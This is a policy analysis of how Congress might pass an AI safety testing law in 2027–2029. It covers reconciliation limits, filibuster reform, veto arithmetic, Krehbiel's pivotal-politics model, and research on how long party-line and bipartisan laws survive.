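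A tax could put some pressure on that developer. Congress could tax training runs above a certain amount of computing power and charge a much lower rate to companies that pass a government test. The 2022 climate law included a charge on excess methane emissions that worked similarly, although Republicans used the 2025 budget bill to postpone it until 2034. A company in a hurry could still pay the tax and skip the test. If Congress set the rate so high that no one would pay, the tax would raise nothing, and the parliamentarian might treat it as a mandate rather than a tax. She might also object that it targeted a handful of firms.

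Grant conditions are a weak tool against frontier developers, which have large revenues and little need for grants. These conditions would work better on universities and state governments.

AI safety measures would also have to compete with the party's whole tax and spending agenda for space in the bill. A party usually gets one reconciliation bill from each budget resolution. Up to 2022, Congress considered 23 such bills under the Byrd rule, and they came from 21 resolutions.

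Under the current Senate rules, a party acting alone may have to write a weaker AI law than the two parties could pass together, even though it has no one to bargain with. A reconciliation bill could fund testing and make untested models more expensive, but it almost certainly couldn't let the government stop a release. Thune and Klobuchar's draft could include that power only because they expected votes from both parties. A party acting alone would need 60 Senate seats, or a change in the rules, to do the same.

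### The numbers from 2027 to 2029

Democrats will have 56 senators in January. Greene notes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) that this is their largest majority since 2009. They have enough votes to pass a reconciliation bill or change the filibuster, but for most other bills they need four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators if everyone votes, 11 more than they have.

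Until January 2029, the veto is a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. If President Trump were willing to sign an AI safety bill, Democrats could probably find four Republican senators to support it. If he were not, they would need 11 to override his veto, whether or not the filibuster still existed. Presidents can also veto reconciliation bills, and had vetoed four by 2022. Abolishing the filibuster in 2027 would therefore do very little for AI safety in the short run, though it could matter a great deal in 2029 if Democrats win the presidency and keep both chambers.

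### Would Democrats change the rule?

The Senate can change its filibuster rules in two ways. It can amend the written rules, but senators can filibuster the amendment, and ending that filibuster takes two-thirds of the senators voting. It can also use the "nuclear option", in which a majority sets a precedent by voting to interpret a rule differently from its text. Democrats used this to end the filibuster for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans extended it to Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Republicans would need 51 votes to use it again, including Vice President Vance's vote if the Senate tied.

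With 56 seats, Democrats can lose five votes and still abolish the filibuster. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) names four members of the caucus who publicly oppose abolition: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King, an independent. If two more joined them, abolition would fail. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) quotes Andy Kim of New Jersey calling a rules change "a double-edged sword" and notes that several of the new Democrats are moderates from Republican-leaning states. Narrower changes, such as a talking filibuster or an exemption for certain kinds of bills, seem to have more support.

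Chuck Schumer has not said what he would do about the filibuster. Senate Democrats re-elected him as their leader on 1 December, reportedly by 38 votes to 12. *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (Stella, 2026) reports that when a journalist raised the issue that day, he said only that the caucus would discuss it "at great length". In January 2022 he forced a vote on a talking filibuster for voting rights bills, but lost because two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, sided with the Republicans. Both have since left the Senate.

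Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer and lost, called the filibuster "anti-democratic" and favored making senators hold the floor. But he also said changing it was "not a day one issue", according to Inquisitr's *Van Hollen pushes filibuster reform with 6 public backers to Schumer's 16* (2026). In a letter to colleagues, he proposed first trying to win over at least four Republicans, and then discussing how much obstruction would justify a change.

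*Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (Krakoff, 2026) outlines another proposal, from the Democrat Jeff Merkley of Oregon and the Republican Steve Daines of Montana. It would keep the 60-vote requirement before final passage for ordinary bills but remove the separate vote to end debate on taking up a bill. It would also cut the 30 hours after cloture to 12. Bipartisan bills that had cleared a committee could pass quickly with two-thirds of the Senate, and those with enough support from both parties, which Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026) calls "robustly bipartisan" bills, could pass with a simple majority.

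An AI bill like Thune and Klobuchar's might qualify for the simple-majority track. The decisive bargaining would then happen in the Commerce Committee, where a few Republicans who accepted mandatory testing could help advance a bill despite opposition from the much larger number who did not. Advocates would still need Republican partners, but fewer, and they could concentrate on one committee. Legislative Procedure objects that the plan would shift power from the full Senate to a subset of its members. That might help AI safety, depending on who sits on the committee.

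The plan needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want to hold the vote before Daines retires in January. Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules* (2026) reports that Van Hollen and Tim Kaine of Virginia have endorsed it. Roll Call wrote in October that the plan was unlikely to take effect soon.

### Why a majority might keep the filibuster

Republicans had their own chance to abolish the filibuster in 2026 and declined. Trump demanded for months that the Senate end it to pass the SAVE America Act, his top legislative priority. Republicans held 53 seats, but Thune said repeatedly that he did not have the votes to change the rule. Mascaro (2026), in *GOP senators look to pass Trump’s voting bill*, writes that Thune and most senators had no interest in abandoning the filibuster. In April an attempt to attach the bill to a reconciliation package also failed, 48 to 50, with Lisa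 Murkowski and Susan Collins among the Republicans voting no. The Senate left for its summer break on 8 August without passing the bill.

Some Republicans thought keeping the filibuster was a mistake. In *Move to End the Filibuster Now* (2026), Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, argues that Democrats will end it when they can, so his party should do it first. He points out that 31 Democrats signed a letter in 2017 promising to keep it, but only two voted to keep it in 2022. His colleagues may have been thinking about the next election. They will have 44 seats in January, enough to block most of what Democrats propose under the rule they kept. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Déjà vu all over again’* draws a parallel with 2022, when the same rule stopped the Democrats' own voting bill.

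The filibuster also protects laws that have already passed. Repealing a law requires passing another one, so a new majority that wants to abolish a testing requirement needs 60 Senate votes, a House majority and the president's signature. Provisions passed through reconciliation are much less protected, because a later majority can usually undo them the same way. If Democrats created a mandatory testing regime in 2029 by abolishing the filibuster, Republicans could repeal it with 51 senators the next time they had unified government.

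Abolishing the filibuster could make a law pass sooner and be repealed sooner without changing the share of time it is in force. In a simple model, each Congress has a constant chance *p* of passing the law when it is not in force and a constant chance *r* of repealing it when it is. Over the long run, the law is in force for *p*/(*p* + *r*) of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 5% and *r* is 2% with the filibuster, and that abolishing it makes both five times as large, 25% and 10%. The law is in force about 71% of the time in both cases, but abolishing the filibuster cuts the average time it takes to pass from 40 years to 8 and the average time it then lasts from 100 years to 20.

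Someone who expects dangerous models within a decade should prefer the second case, even though the law is five times as likely to be repealed in any given Congress. That risk gives more reason to hesitate to anyone who thinks the danger will last for generations, particularly if the law has already passed. The model also assumes that abolition would speed up passage and repeal equally. If companies adapt to a law and voters come to rely on it, repeal could remain difficult even when 51 votes are enough.

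## Does party polarization stop Congress from passing laws?

Polarization, the distance between the two parties' positions in Congress, makes new laws less likely on the subjects the parties fight over, but it has not stopped Congress from legislating. Even in recent years, majorities of both parties supported most of the laws that passed. The Senate's 60-vote rule blocks most bills that only one party supports, so this pattern is weaker evidence that bipartisanship works than it seems.

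### A model with 100 senators

The best-known model of gridlock comes from political scientist Keith Krehbiel's 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*. He argues that the decisive vote on a bill usually belongs to the senator who can complete the coalition needed to end a filibuster or override a veto. He calls these senators pivots, and they are politically well away from the middle of the chamber.

Suppose 100 senators stand along a line numbered from 0 (the strictest rules on business that anyone wants) to 100 (no rules). At first they are spread evenly, so the 1st senator stands at 1 and the 100th at 100. Each votes for a bill if it would move policy closer to their own position. The president stands at 100 and vetoes anything stricter than current law.

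Supporters of a stricter law gather votes starting from the left. They need the 60th senator from the left to end a filibuster and the 67th to override the president's veto. Supporters of a looser law start from the right. The president will sign their bill, so they need only 60 votes, which takes them to the 41st senator from the left. If current policy lies between the positions of the 41st and 67th senators, neither side can change it, because the 67th already finds it too strict and the 41st already finds it too loose.

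Now suppose the parties move apart. The 56 Democrats are spaced every half point from 10 to 37.5, and the 44 Republicans every half point from 65 to 86.5. The 41st senator is now at 30 and the 67th at 70, so the blocked range has grown from 26 points to 40.

Policies outside the range can still change, but only as far as the pivotal senator will accept over the old law. With the senators spread evenly, a policy at 80 is 13 points from the 67th senator, who will accept a new policy as low as 54, 13 points away on the other side. After the parties separate, the limit rises to 60.

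| Current policy | Senators spread evenly | Parties far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Can loosen to 47 | Stuck |
| 55 | Stuck | Stuck |
| 69 | Can tighten to 65 | Stuck |
| 80 | Can tighten to 54 | Can tighten to 60 |

These positions are invented, but Congress follows the same pattern. Barber and McCarty (2018) explain that the filibuster and veto pivots almost always belong to different parties, so they move apart when the parties do. Polarization and a 1975 rule change, which cut the votes needed to end debate from two-thirds to three-fifths, account for more than 75% of the variation in the width of the blocked range since the Second World War.

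In the model, a new president alone can change little. With a Democrat in the White House, supporters of a stricter law would need the 60th senator's vote instead of the 67th's. In the polarized example, that moves the decisive position only from 70 to 66.5, because the 60th senator is still a Republican. If Democrats also abolished the filibuster, the decisive senator would be a Democrat, at about 35.

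### What the model predicts for a new subject

Most federal policy results from earlier bargains, so it tends to sit inside the blocked range. But there is almost no federal law on AI safety. If the absence of law puts current policy at 95, and the 67th senator prefers light rules at 70, that senator should accept anything down to 45, which is as far from 70 as 95 is. The model therefore predicts that Congress can pass a fairly strong law, even over a veto.

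Congress has not done so, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The 67th senator may want much less regulation than in the example. If that senator is at 90, he or she would accept nothing stricter than 85, perhaps a reporting rule with small fines. The starting point also includes some regulation already, because California and New York have passed frontier AI laws. A federal bill that overrides those laws could be stricter than current policy in one state and looser in another, which a single line cannot represent. Finally, senators in the model vote on the policy alone, but many real senators also care which party gets the credit.

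The model also implies a risk in accepting any law that can pass, because a weak law can block a stronger one. If Congress passes a weak law at 60, policy moves from the edge of the scale into the blocked range, where nobody can repeal or strengthen the law. Lecture slides on Krehbiel's theory from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) state the general rule that moderate policies are hard to move, and that when policy does swing, it often swings dramatically. Researchers at Penn State found a similar pattern in federal budgets. As polarization rose in the 1990s and under President Obama, the periods without change grew longer and Congress passed fewer bills, but those bills included large changes.

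This gives advocates some reason to hold out for a strong first law, though less if AI changes quickly. A law written for the models of 2027 might cover so little by 2032 that policy would in effect have drifted back toward 95, and Congress could then act again. Holding out also means having no law in the meantime.

### Three ways to count

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) tested whether Congress gets less done when the parties split control of government. As Binder describes in *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), Mayhew listed the landmark laws of each two-year Congress from 1946 to 1990, combining judgments made at the time with those of policy specialists looking back, and later extended the list to 2012. Unified government produced hardly more major laws than divided government.

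Sarah Binder objects that a count of laws should be compared with the number of issues that called for legislation. Ten major laws would be a good record if the country had twelve urgent problems but a poor one if it had forty. To measure the agenda, she listed every legislative issue discussed in the *New York Times*'s unsigned editorials between 1947 and 2012. She treated an issue as salient if it came up in at least four editorials during one Congress, then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on it.

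By this measure, deadlock has risen over the decades. In 2011–2012 lawmakers left 71% of the salient issues unresolved, tying 1999–2000 for the highest share in the series. Polarization increased deadlock, and so did disagreement between the House and the Senate, which the simple model above leaves out. Divided government had a weaker effect, which was clear in Binder's original data through 2000 but fell just short of statistical significance when later years were added (p = 0.07). The main reason was 2003–2004, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers but 60% of the salient issues were left unresolved, compared with an average of 40% under unified government.

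Nolan McCarty also counted laws, but he compared Congresses by polarization instead of party control. Barber and McCarty report that the ten least polarized Congresses in his data passed almost 16 significant laws each, while the ten most polarized passed slightly more than 10. After controlling for other influences, he estimated that the least polarized Congress would produce between 60% and 166% more significant laws than the most polarized one. That range is wide, but even 60% is a large difference.

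McCarty and Mayhew can both be right. Mayhew studied whether it mattered who held power, and for much of his period the parties overlapped enough to make deals whoever held it. *The Bicameral Roots of Congressional Deadlock (2020)* argues that polarization reduces output only under one pattern of divided government, which, judging by its title, is probably when each party holds one chamber. If that is right, the prospects for passing laws in 2027 and 2028 may be better than in most periods of divided government, since Democrats will hold both chambers, though they will still face the veto.

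Researchers disagree more sharply about whether Congress has become less productive at all. Curry and Lee (2026) point out in *Congress as Problem Solver* that Congress passes fewer but much longer laws than it did in the mid-twentieth century. The Congresses of 2019–2020 and 2021–2022 set records for the number of pages enacted. In UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, the political scientist Craig Volden counts more than 200 bills that became law on their own in the Congress of 2023–2024 and another 200 that did so inside larger packages, nearly as many as in the previous Congress. But a 2025 article by Dmitrii Lebedev, cited in The Fulcrum, finds that the 2023–2024 Congress enacted fewer *major* laws than any other in the modern era.

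Both can be true, because Congress can pass thousands of pages on defense and veterans' benefits without addressing the subject an advocate cares about. Binder's share of unresolved issues is the most useful figure for someone who wants a law on one prominent subject, although it has flaws. It relies on one newspaper's view of what matters, and it counts weak laws as successes. For example, it counts the highway issue as resolved by a bill that lasted two years instead of the usual six and left the program's finances unsettled.

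### How majorities get their way

James Curry and Frances Lee have the most detailed evidence on how laws pass in a polarized Congress. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that majorities of both parties supported more than 80% of the laws enacted between 2012 and 2022. Many of those laws were minor, but majorities of both parties also supported 64% of the important ones, of which an average Congress passes about a dozen. Nine in ten important laws received votes from at least a tenth of the minority party.

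Curry and Lee also examined what majority parties were trying to do. From leaders' opening speeches and the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for their priorities, they collected 312 agenda items from 1985 to 2024. Majorities got a law on 152 of them, so they failed on their own priorities slightly more than half the time. The successes came about in four ways, and a few involved more than one:

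- In 54%, the majority began with a strong partisan proposal and then **backed down** on the contentious parts to win votes from the minority.
- In 33%, it **sought broad support** from the start.
- In 8%, it **traded**, putting some of the minority's priorities into the same package.
- In 14%, it **steamrolled** the minority, passing a law the other party strongly opposed without significant concessions.

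About 21 of the 312 priorities, or 7%, were steamrolls. Curry and Lee's earlier research used a stricter test. According to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?*, it found that between 1985 and 2016 majorities had only 10 clear victories on 254 priorities without support from the minority's members and top leaders. Curry and Lee see no trend over four decades. Party leaders have become much more powerful and their parties more united, but they have not become better at passing laws without the other party's support.

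More than half of the successes began as one party's proposal. This matters for AI safety because a party can evidently champion a cause, meet resistance and still end up with a bipartisan law. But Curry and Lee classify only the priorities that became law. Some of the 160 failures may also have started as partisan proposals on which the minority refused to bargain, so their figures do not measure how much an early partisan fight reduces the chance of a deal.

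### Does bipartisanship work, or is it just what survives?

Suppose a majority party with 53 senators introduces 40 bills that the other party opposes and 10 that both parties like. The filibuster blocks all 40. Five of the other 10 pass, and five run out of time. Every law that year is bipartisan, even though half of the bipartisan bills failed. Someone who looked only at the laws would conclude that bipartisanship was a reliable way to pass bills.

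Much of the bipartisanship in the statistics must come from the Senate's 60-vote rule, because a party that can pass its top priority without the minority often does. Curry and Lee list seven partisan steamrolls between 2009 and 2025, counting the 14 measures that repealed Obama-era regulations in 2017 as one. All seven happened under unified government, and six relied on procedures that avoid the filibuster. The exception was the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, which passed when Democrats held 59 Senate seats and could win over a few Republicans.

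The rule explains only part of the problem, since parties also fail to pass laws when 51 votes are enough. Republicans could not agree on a replacement for the Affordable Care Act in 2017, and Democrats could not agree on President Biden's Build Back Better plan. When a majority is narrow, a few members who disagree with their own party can defeat its bill. Legislators also sometimes vote for the other party's bills when their votes aren't needed, as New York's Republicans did with the RAISE Act.

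Bipartisan bills also fail, including some with far more support than any AI safety bill has had. According to The Preamble's *Is Bipartisanship Dead?*, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in 2024, and the House never voted on it. In 2013, about two-thirds of the Senate voted for an immigration bill written by four senators from each party, but the House never voted on that either. Speaker John Boehner would not bring it to the floor because most House Republicans disliked it, and some Democrats thought it conceded too much on border security. Congress had not passed a comprehensive immigration law since 1986.

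There is some direct evidence that individual legislators benefit from working across party lines. Dobson and Lollis (2026) cite research finding that broad coalitions help members turn a greater share of their own bills into law. This may be partly because uncontroversial bills attract more supporters. The research also compares members of Congress with one another, rather than comparing two strategies for passing the same difficult law.

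Votes from both parties are therefore nearly essential for most of what AI safety advocates want, because orders to companies probably can't go through the budget process. Curry and Lee's evidence does not show that asking for those votes will produce them. Their estimate is also discouraging for anyone who plans to wait for unified government, since a president whose party controls both chambers can generally expect only one or two important laws without support from the minority party. Those laws have mostly dealt with taxes, health care and emergency spending, one of which AI safety would have to displace.

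### How the parties reach a deal

Two of Curry and Lee's cases show how opponents can agree even when placing them on a single left-right scale suggests they can't. The first is the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020. Republicans proposed $1 trillion for businesses, households and health care, which Democrats called grossly inadequate. The negotiators kept the Republican priorities and added Democratic ones until the total reached $2.2 trillion. The second is that December's relief package, for which each party dropped a priority instead. Democrats gave up aid to state and local governments, Republicans gave up protection from pandemic lawsuits, and Congress passed the remaining $900 billion.

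The second case is the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which closed gaps in the rules for counting presidential votes that Donald Trump had tried to exploit after the 2020 election. A House version that was plainly aimed at Trump won 10 Republican votes. In the Senate, a group of 16 led by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, kept the bill to technical repairs and left out voting rights and campaign finance. Amy Klobuchar then led the talks that satisfied House Democrats without losing Senate Republicans. The effort took more than a year, and the bill became law as part of a spending package.

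Klobuchar's AI talks with Thune resemble the first case more than the second. The obvious addition for Republicans is preemption, and many safety groups would rather have no bill than accept it. A safety law also cannot satisfy both sides by growing, as pandemic relief did, because one side wants fewer duties on companies. A narrower bill looks more promising. If it only created a federal testing program, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, it would leave preemption and rulemaking for later. But it would also leave out much of what Democrats want. The Electoral Count Act was easier to narrow because both parties agreed that the old law was defective.

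A crisis can make agreement much easier. Binder found that Congress acted on all eight salient issues that arose directly from the attacks of September 11, 2001, but deadlocked on just under half of the other salient issues in the same two years. An AI disaster might produce the same unity. But AI safety laws are supposed to prevent such a disaster, and a law passed in a hurry afterwards could be badly designed.

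### When the president takes a side

Frances Lee has also studied why the parties oppose each other on subjects that have little to do with left and right. In *Dividers, not uniters*, which covers the Senate from 1981 to 2004, she argues that presidents tend to deepen party disagreement on whatever they champion. Because the president is a party's most visible member, a presidential success helps that party at the next election. Members of the other party gain little by contributing to it and may hurt themselves, so they have a reason to vote no even if they would have liked the same bill from somebody else.

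Lee's book *Beyond Ideology* develops this into a wider theory of "teamsmanship". As Barber and McCarty summarize the result, divisions on nonideological issues have grown along with those on ideological ones. Lee expects teamsmanship to last as long as both parties have a realistic chance of winning control. Presidents may also choose subjects that already divided the parties, which would make their influence look larger than it is. Lee examines that possibility in an appendix.

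This effect could be large for AI safety. Views about machines that escape human control do not follow from views about taxes or abortion, and Hawley and Sanders are both more worried than their party leaders. Legislators without a settled position have more reason to follow their party. Trump's September post dismissing guardrails made a Republican vote for Thune's bill something like a vote against Trump. If he instead demanded a safety law, he could probably bring many Republicans with him. Some Democrats would hate to give him the victory, but they have promised voters action on AI and would find it awkward to refuse.

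Lee's account suggests a different danger in 2029. If a Democratic president made AI safety a signature cause, Republicans such as Hawley would have a new reason to vote against bills they now sponsor. The president's support would help the issue compete for Democrats' attention, and might make it the subject of one of the one or two party-line laws that a unified government usually passes. But if Democrats still needed 60 votes, the president might do better to let senators from both parties sponsor the bill, and to say little about it before signing it.

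## Are laws passed by one party repealed more often?

Laws passed by one party are probably repealed more often, but the evidence is thinner than politicians tend to assume. *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?* (Nyhan 2009) collects warnings from Democratic senators that President Obama's health reform needed Republican votes to last. Ron Wyden feared repeal "in a couple of years" without them, and Max Baucus thought using reconciliation would make the law unsustainable. Later research partly supports them, finding that if two laws receive the same number of votes, Congress is more likely to repeal the one whose votes came only from the majority party. But Congress is less likely to amend laws it passed under unified government, and in 1989 it repealed a major health law less than 18 months after passing it with large majorities in both chambers.

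### How researchers estimate the risk

Researchers measure the risk of repeal with survival analysis, a method epidemiologists often use to study how long patients live with an illness. They calculate each year's risk by dividing the number of laws Congress repealed that year by the number in force when the year began. A simple count of repeals would be misleading because recent laws have had little time to be repealed.

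Suppose researchers follow 100 laws. Congress repeals 5 of them in their first year, a risk of 5%. Another 45 are so recent that the data stop after their first year, so they drop out of the calculation. That leaves 50 laws for the second year. Congress repeals 5 of those, a risk of 10%. A law's chance of lasting both years is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Simply counting 10 repeals out of 100 laws would give 90%, because it treats the 45 recent laws as if they had lasted both years.

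Researchers then estimate how the risk changes with features of the law, or of the Congress in office that year. Small differences in yearly risk add up. At a constant risk of 1% a year, 82% of laws last at least 20 years, but at 2% only 67% do.

The main studies of federal law are Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*; Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010); Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*; and *The roots of legislative durability*, a University of Texas dissertation. They do not all define the end of a law the same way, and most contain little about who voted for the law.

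| Study | What it follows | What counts as the end | Bearing on party-line laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant laws | Amendment | Some: it covers party control at enactment and the closeness of the vote |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 federal programs created from 1971 to 2003 | Major change or termination | None directly: it covers later changes of control |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Major laws, 1877–2012 | Repeal | None directly: it covers the strength of later majorities |
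| *The roots of legislative durability* | 268,935 provisions, 1789–2012 | End of the provision | None directly: it covers how Congress handled the bill, and later changes of control |

### Unified government and close votes

Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend laws it had passed either under divided government or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. They argue that a strong, united coalition can entrench its policies, while a diverse one writes laws that later Congresses reopen. *Stepping on Congress* (Maltzman, Mark and colleagues, 2014) reports that laws from divided government also end up in court more often. Perhaps compromises leave vague wording for judges to interpret.

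A law passed under unified government is not necessarily a party-line law, because most laws get votes from both parties whoever is in power. These findings are therefore less encouraging than they seem for a party that wants to act alone. Amendments that improve a law also count against it in this measure. For example, an AI testing law that Congress updated every three years to keep up with new models would count as short-lived.

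The closeness of the vote is more relevant to the question. Nyhan explains that Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress more often amended laws that had passed narrowly, as well as long, complex ones. They measured closeness by the share of legislators voting yes in whichever chamber had the tighter vote. That share depends on both the size of the majority party and how much support the law drew from the minority. To reach 60 Senate votes, Democrats needed only one vote from outside the party in June 2009, when they held 59 seats, while Republicans would have needed ten in early 2001, when they held 50.

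Nyhan asked Shipan about this, and Shipan ran a preliminary re-analysis of the data. The number of minority-party votes against a bill had no statistically significant effect on whether Congress later amended it. In a follow-up project, Maltzman and Shipan examined whether bipartisan agreement makes laws last longer, but their report does not list it among the conditions that did. These results do not support the senators' warning, at least for amendments, though opposition votes could have an effect too small for the data to detect.

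### What happens when the other party returns

The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports Berry, Burden and Howell's findings that Congress cut, altered and ended federal programs at a higher rate after control of Congress changed parties, and that terminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. The political scientist Eric Patashnik gave their main figures in an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, including about a 1% chance of ending. About 15% of programs ended within 20 years. Those that lasted about a decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

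Ragusa and Birkhead looked only at major repeals, which they identified from old newspapers and reference books because no government publication lists them. They found that repeal became more likely as the coalition that had passed a law lost seats. It became less likely when the House and Senate were politically far apart, presumably because the two chambers had as much trouble agreeing on repeal as on other legislation. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

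The strongest influences on repeal were the new majority's unity and how long it had been out of power, and each strengthened the other's effect. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 for the first time in four decades. By the model's estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208%, for example from 1% to about 3%. Greater unity made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

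By this account, how much danger an AI safety law faces depends heavily on which Republican majority inherits it. Neither party has since spent close to four decades in the minority, so a new majority is less likely to have a long list of laws it wants to undo. Republicans also disagree among themselves about AI. If they united against safety law, both party-line and bipartisan laws would be in more danger, though a party-line law might have helped unite them.

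The dissertation traced how long each provision of federal law lasted, using volumes of the United States Code, the official compilation of those laws. Provisions lasted longest when Congress deliberated at length, sent them through several committees, allowed amendments, kept unrelated material out of the bill, and voted before the last moments of a session. They also lasted longer in areas where Congress already had experience. Their survival still depended on later changes in party control and on whether the public wanted a more or less active government.

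These results are a problem for both routes. A party that uses reconciliation gets only 20 hours of Senate debate, and its AI provisions would be mixed with unrelated taxes and spending. But a bipartisan deal could easily be rushed through a lame-duck session or attached to a spending package. Congress also has so little experience regulating frontier AI that its first law on the subject may be fragile whoever votes for it.

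### A direct comparison of who voted

Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse* (2020), does compare laws by the source of their votes. As Patashnik describes the finding, Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one that half of each party supported, regardless of the total number of votes. For example, if two laws each passed the Senate with 60 votes, Congress would be more likely to repeal one with all 60 from the majority than one with 35 from the majority and 25 from the minority.

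Patashnik attributes this to parties being good at organizing opposition. If a whole party is angry about a law when it passes and stays angry, it will probably attack the law when it returns to power. He does not think this makes party-line laws a waste of effort, since many of the things Democrats want will never get Republican votes.

This is the best evidence for the fear of one-party ownership. It is compatible with Shipan's result, because Congress amends laws for many routine reasons, while repealing one means rejecting it. Patashnik does not say how much greater the risk of repeal is. An increase from 1% a year to 1.2% would hardly affect an advocate's choice, but an increase to 3% might decide it.

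### Why a raw comparison misleads

Parties tend to pass laws alone on particular subjects, and those laws might have been vulnerable anyway, which statisticians call a selection problem. Suppose that ambitious laws have a 3% yearly risk of repeal and modest ones 1%, no matter who votes for them. If four-fifths of party-line laws are ambitious, but only one-fifth of bipartisan laws are, the average risk is 2.6% for party-line laws and 1.4% for bipartisan ones. Party-line laws would be repealed almost twice as often, even though opposition votes have no effect on the risk in this example.

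Something like it probably affects the real figures. Recent party-line laws have mostly dealt with taxes, health care and emergency spending, and tax laws are among the laws Congress repeals most often. Many recent party-line laws also passed through reconciliation, which makes them easier to undo. A mandatory testing law that passed with 60 votes would have neither weakness, even if all 60 senators came from the same party.

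Algara and Ryan point out that a majority may have to moderate a bill to win over the minority, and then gains less from passing it. A bipartisan law might last longer simply because it does less that anybody wants to undo. Nyhan distinguishes this from a second possibility, that a broad coalition protects a law because more legislators would have to change their minds to reverse it. If the votes provide the protection, AI safety advocates should recruit Republican co-sponsors wherever they can. If the concessions provide it, advocates have to decide how far to weaken a law to make it last.

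Vote counts do not measure concessions well either. Algara and Ryan note that Democrats repeatedly moderated the Affordable Care Act to try to win Republican votes and got none on final passage. The roll call therefore shows no sign of those concessions.

There are also few party-line laws to study. According to LegBranch's *Congress May Be More Bipartisan Than You Think*, landmark laws have on average won the votes of more than 65% of the minority party in the House. The figure fell below half in only two of the Congresses studied, 1993–1994 and 2009–2010. With so few examples, the fate of one or two famous laws can sway the result.

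Researchers can sometimes avoid selection bias by comparing measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. *How long do policy changes matter* summarizes such a study of more than 800 state policies that went to close referendums since 1900. The results were all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so chance played a large part in which ones passed. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Passing a law evidently has a lasting effect, even when nearly half the voters opposed it.

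That study compares winning with losing, though, not party-line laws with bipartisan ones. Congress may also differ from referendums, since failed proposals in the study's smaller congressional sample often passed later in a weaker form. The study attributes most of the persistence to people no longer thinking about a policy after the vote. Policies that attracted more interest afterwards were less persistent. AI is likely to keep attracting interest, so an AI law may be less secure than the average referendum result suggests.

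### A bipartisan law that quickly collapsed

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 had very strong support for a major law. It expanded Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, by limiting what patients paid for hospital stays and doctors' bills and adding coverage for prescription drugs. The House approved the final version 328 to 72 and the Senate 86 to 11, and President Reagan, a Republican, signed it in July 1988. In October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal it, and the repeal became law that December.

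Congress had made Medicare members pay for the expansion. They all paid a higher premium, and the roughly four in ten with higher incomes also owed a surtax of up to $800 for 1989. Many of those who owed the surtax already had similar coverage from a former employer or a private policy, so they felt they were paying twice. The surtax began two years before the main drug benefit was due. The law also left out long-term nursing home care, which many older people worried about more than hospital bills. Patashnik says the law collapsed because of its own problems.

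Votes from both parties did little to protect the law, because legislators in both parties were hearing from the same angry constituents. We can't judge from one case how often this happens, and this one is partly consistent with Maltzman and Shipan's findings, since Democrats controlled Congress while Reagan was president. But it shows that the broad coalition that passed a law can disappear if people dislike the law in practice. An AI safety law would put most of its visible costs on a few companies, so a voter revolt seems less likely. One could still happen if the government withdrew a model that millions of people used every day and could not explain the danger convincingly.

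### Laws that pass in a crisis

In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) study both successful and failed campaigns for repeal. To find the largest ones, they used Ragusa and Birkhead's count of New York Times articles that contained both "Congress" and "repeal". After 1900, the count has five peaks that are more than twice as high as any other. Mayhew and Yan set aside the 1939 peak, about American neutrality in the coming war, because it concerned foreign policy. The other four belong to three domestic campaigns, against Prohibition, the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 and the Affordable Care Act. In each case, at least one party platform also called for repeal.

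Of the campaigns to repeal Prohibition, the Taft–Hartley Act and the Affordable Care Act, only the one against Prohibition succeeded. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the production and sale of alcohol, needed the approval of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and party seems to have played no role in how Congress handled it. Republicans led the effort to pass Taft–Hartley, which restricted labor unions, but most House Democrats voted for it too. Its opponents soon concentrated on a single clause, which they have never removed. The Affordable Care Act is the only one of the three that passed on a party-line vote, and it survived the 2017 repeal effort.

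Mayhew and Yan argue that crises created the conditions for all three conflicts. The American system makes it hard to pass anything in normal times, but a crisis can create a temporary majority or mood. Those in power use it to address the crisis and to achieve goals they otherwise could not. When the crisis ends, politics returns to roughly its earlier balance, and the people who lost begin to fight back.

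The campaign for Prohibition had stalled before the First World War. The war made grain more valuable and let campaigners portray German American brewers as disloyal. Congress approved the amendment without holding hearings, and the states ratified it in 13 months. Fourteen years later, during the Great Depression, legalizing alcohol was expected to create jobs and raise tax revenue, and the states ratified the repeal in nine months. The Depression had also produced the large Democratic majorities that passed the labor law of 1935. Taft–Hartley was a reaction to that law. The financial crisis of 2008 probably helped Democrats reach the 60 Senate seats they needed for health reform.

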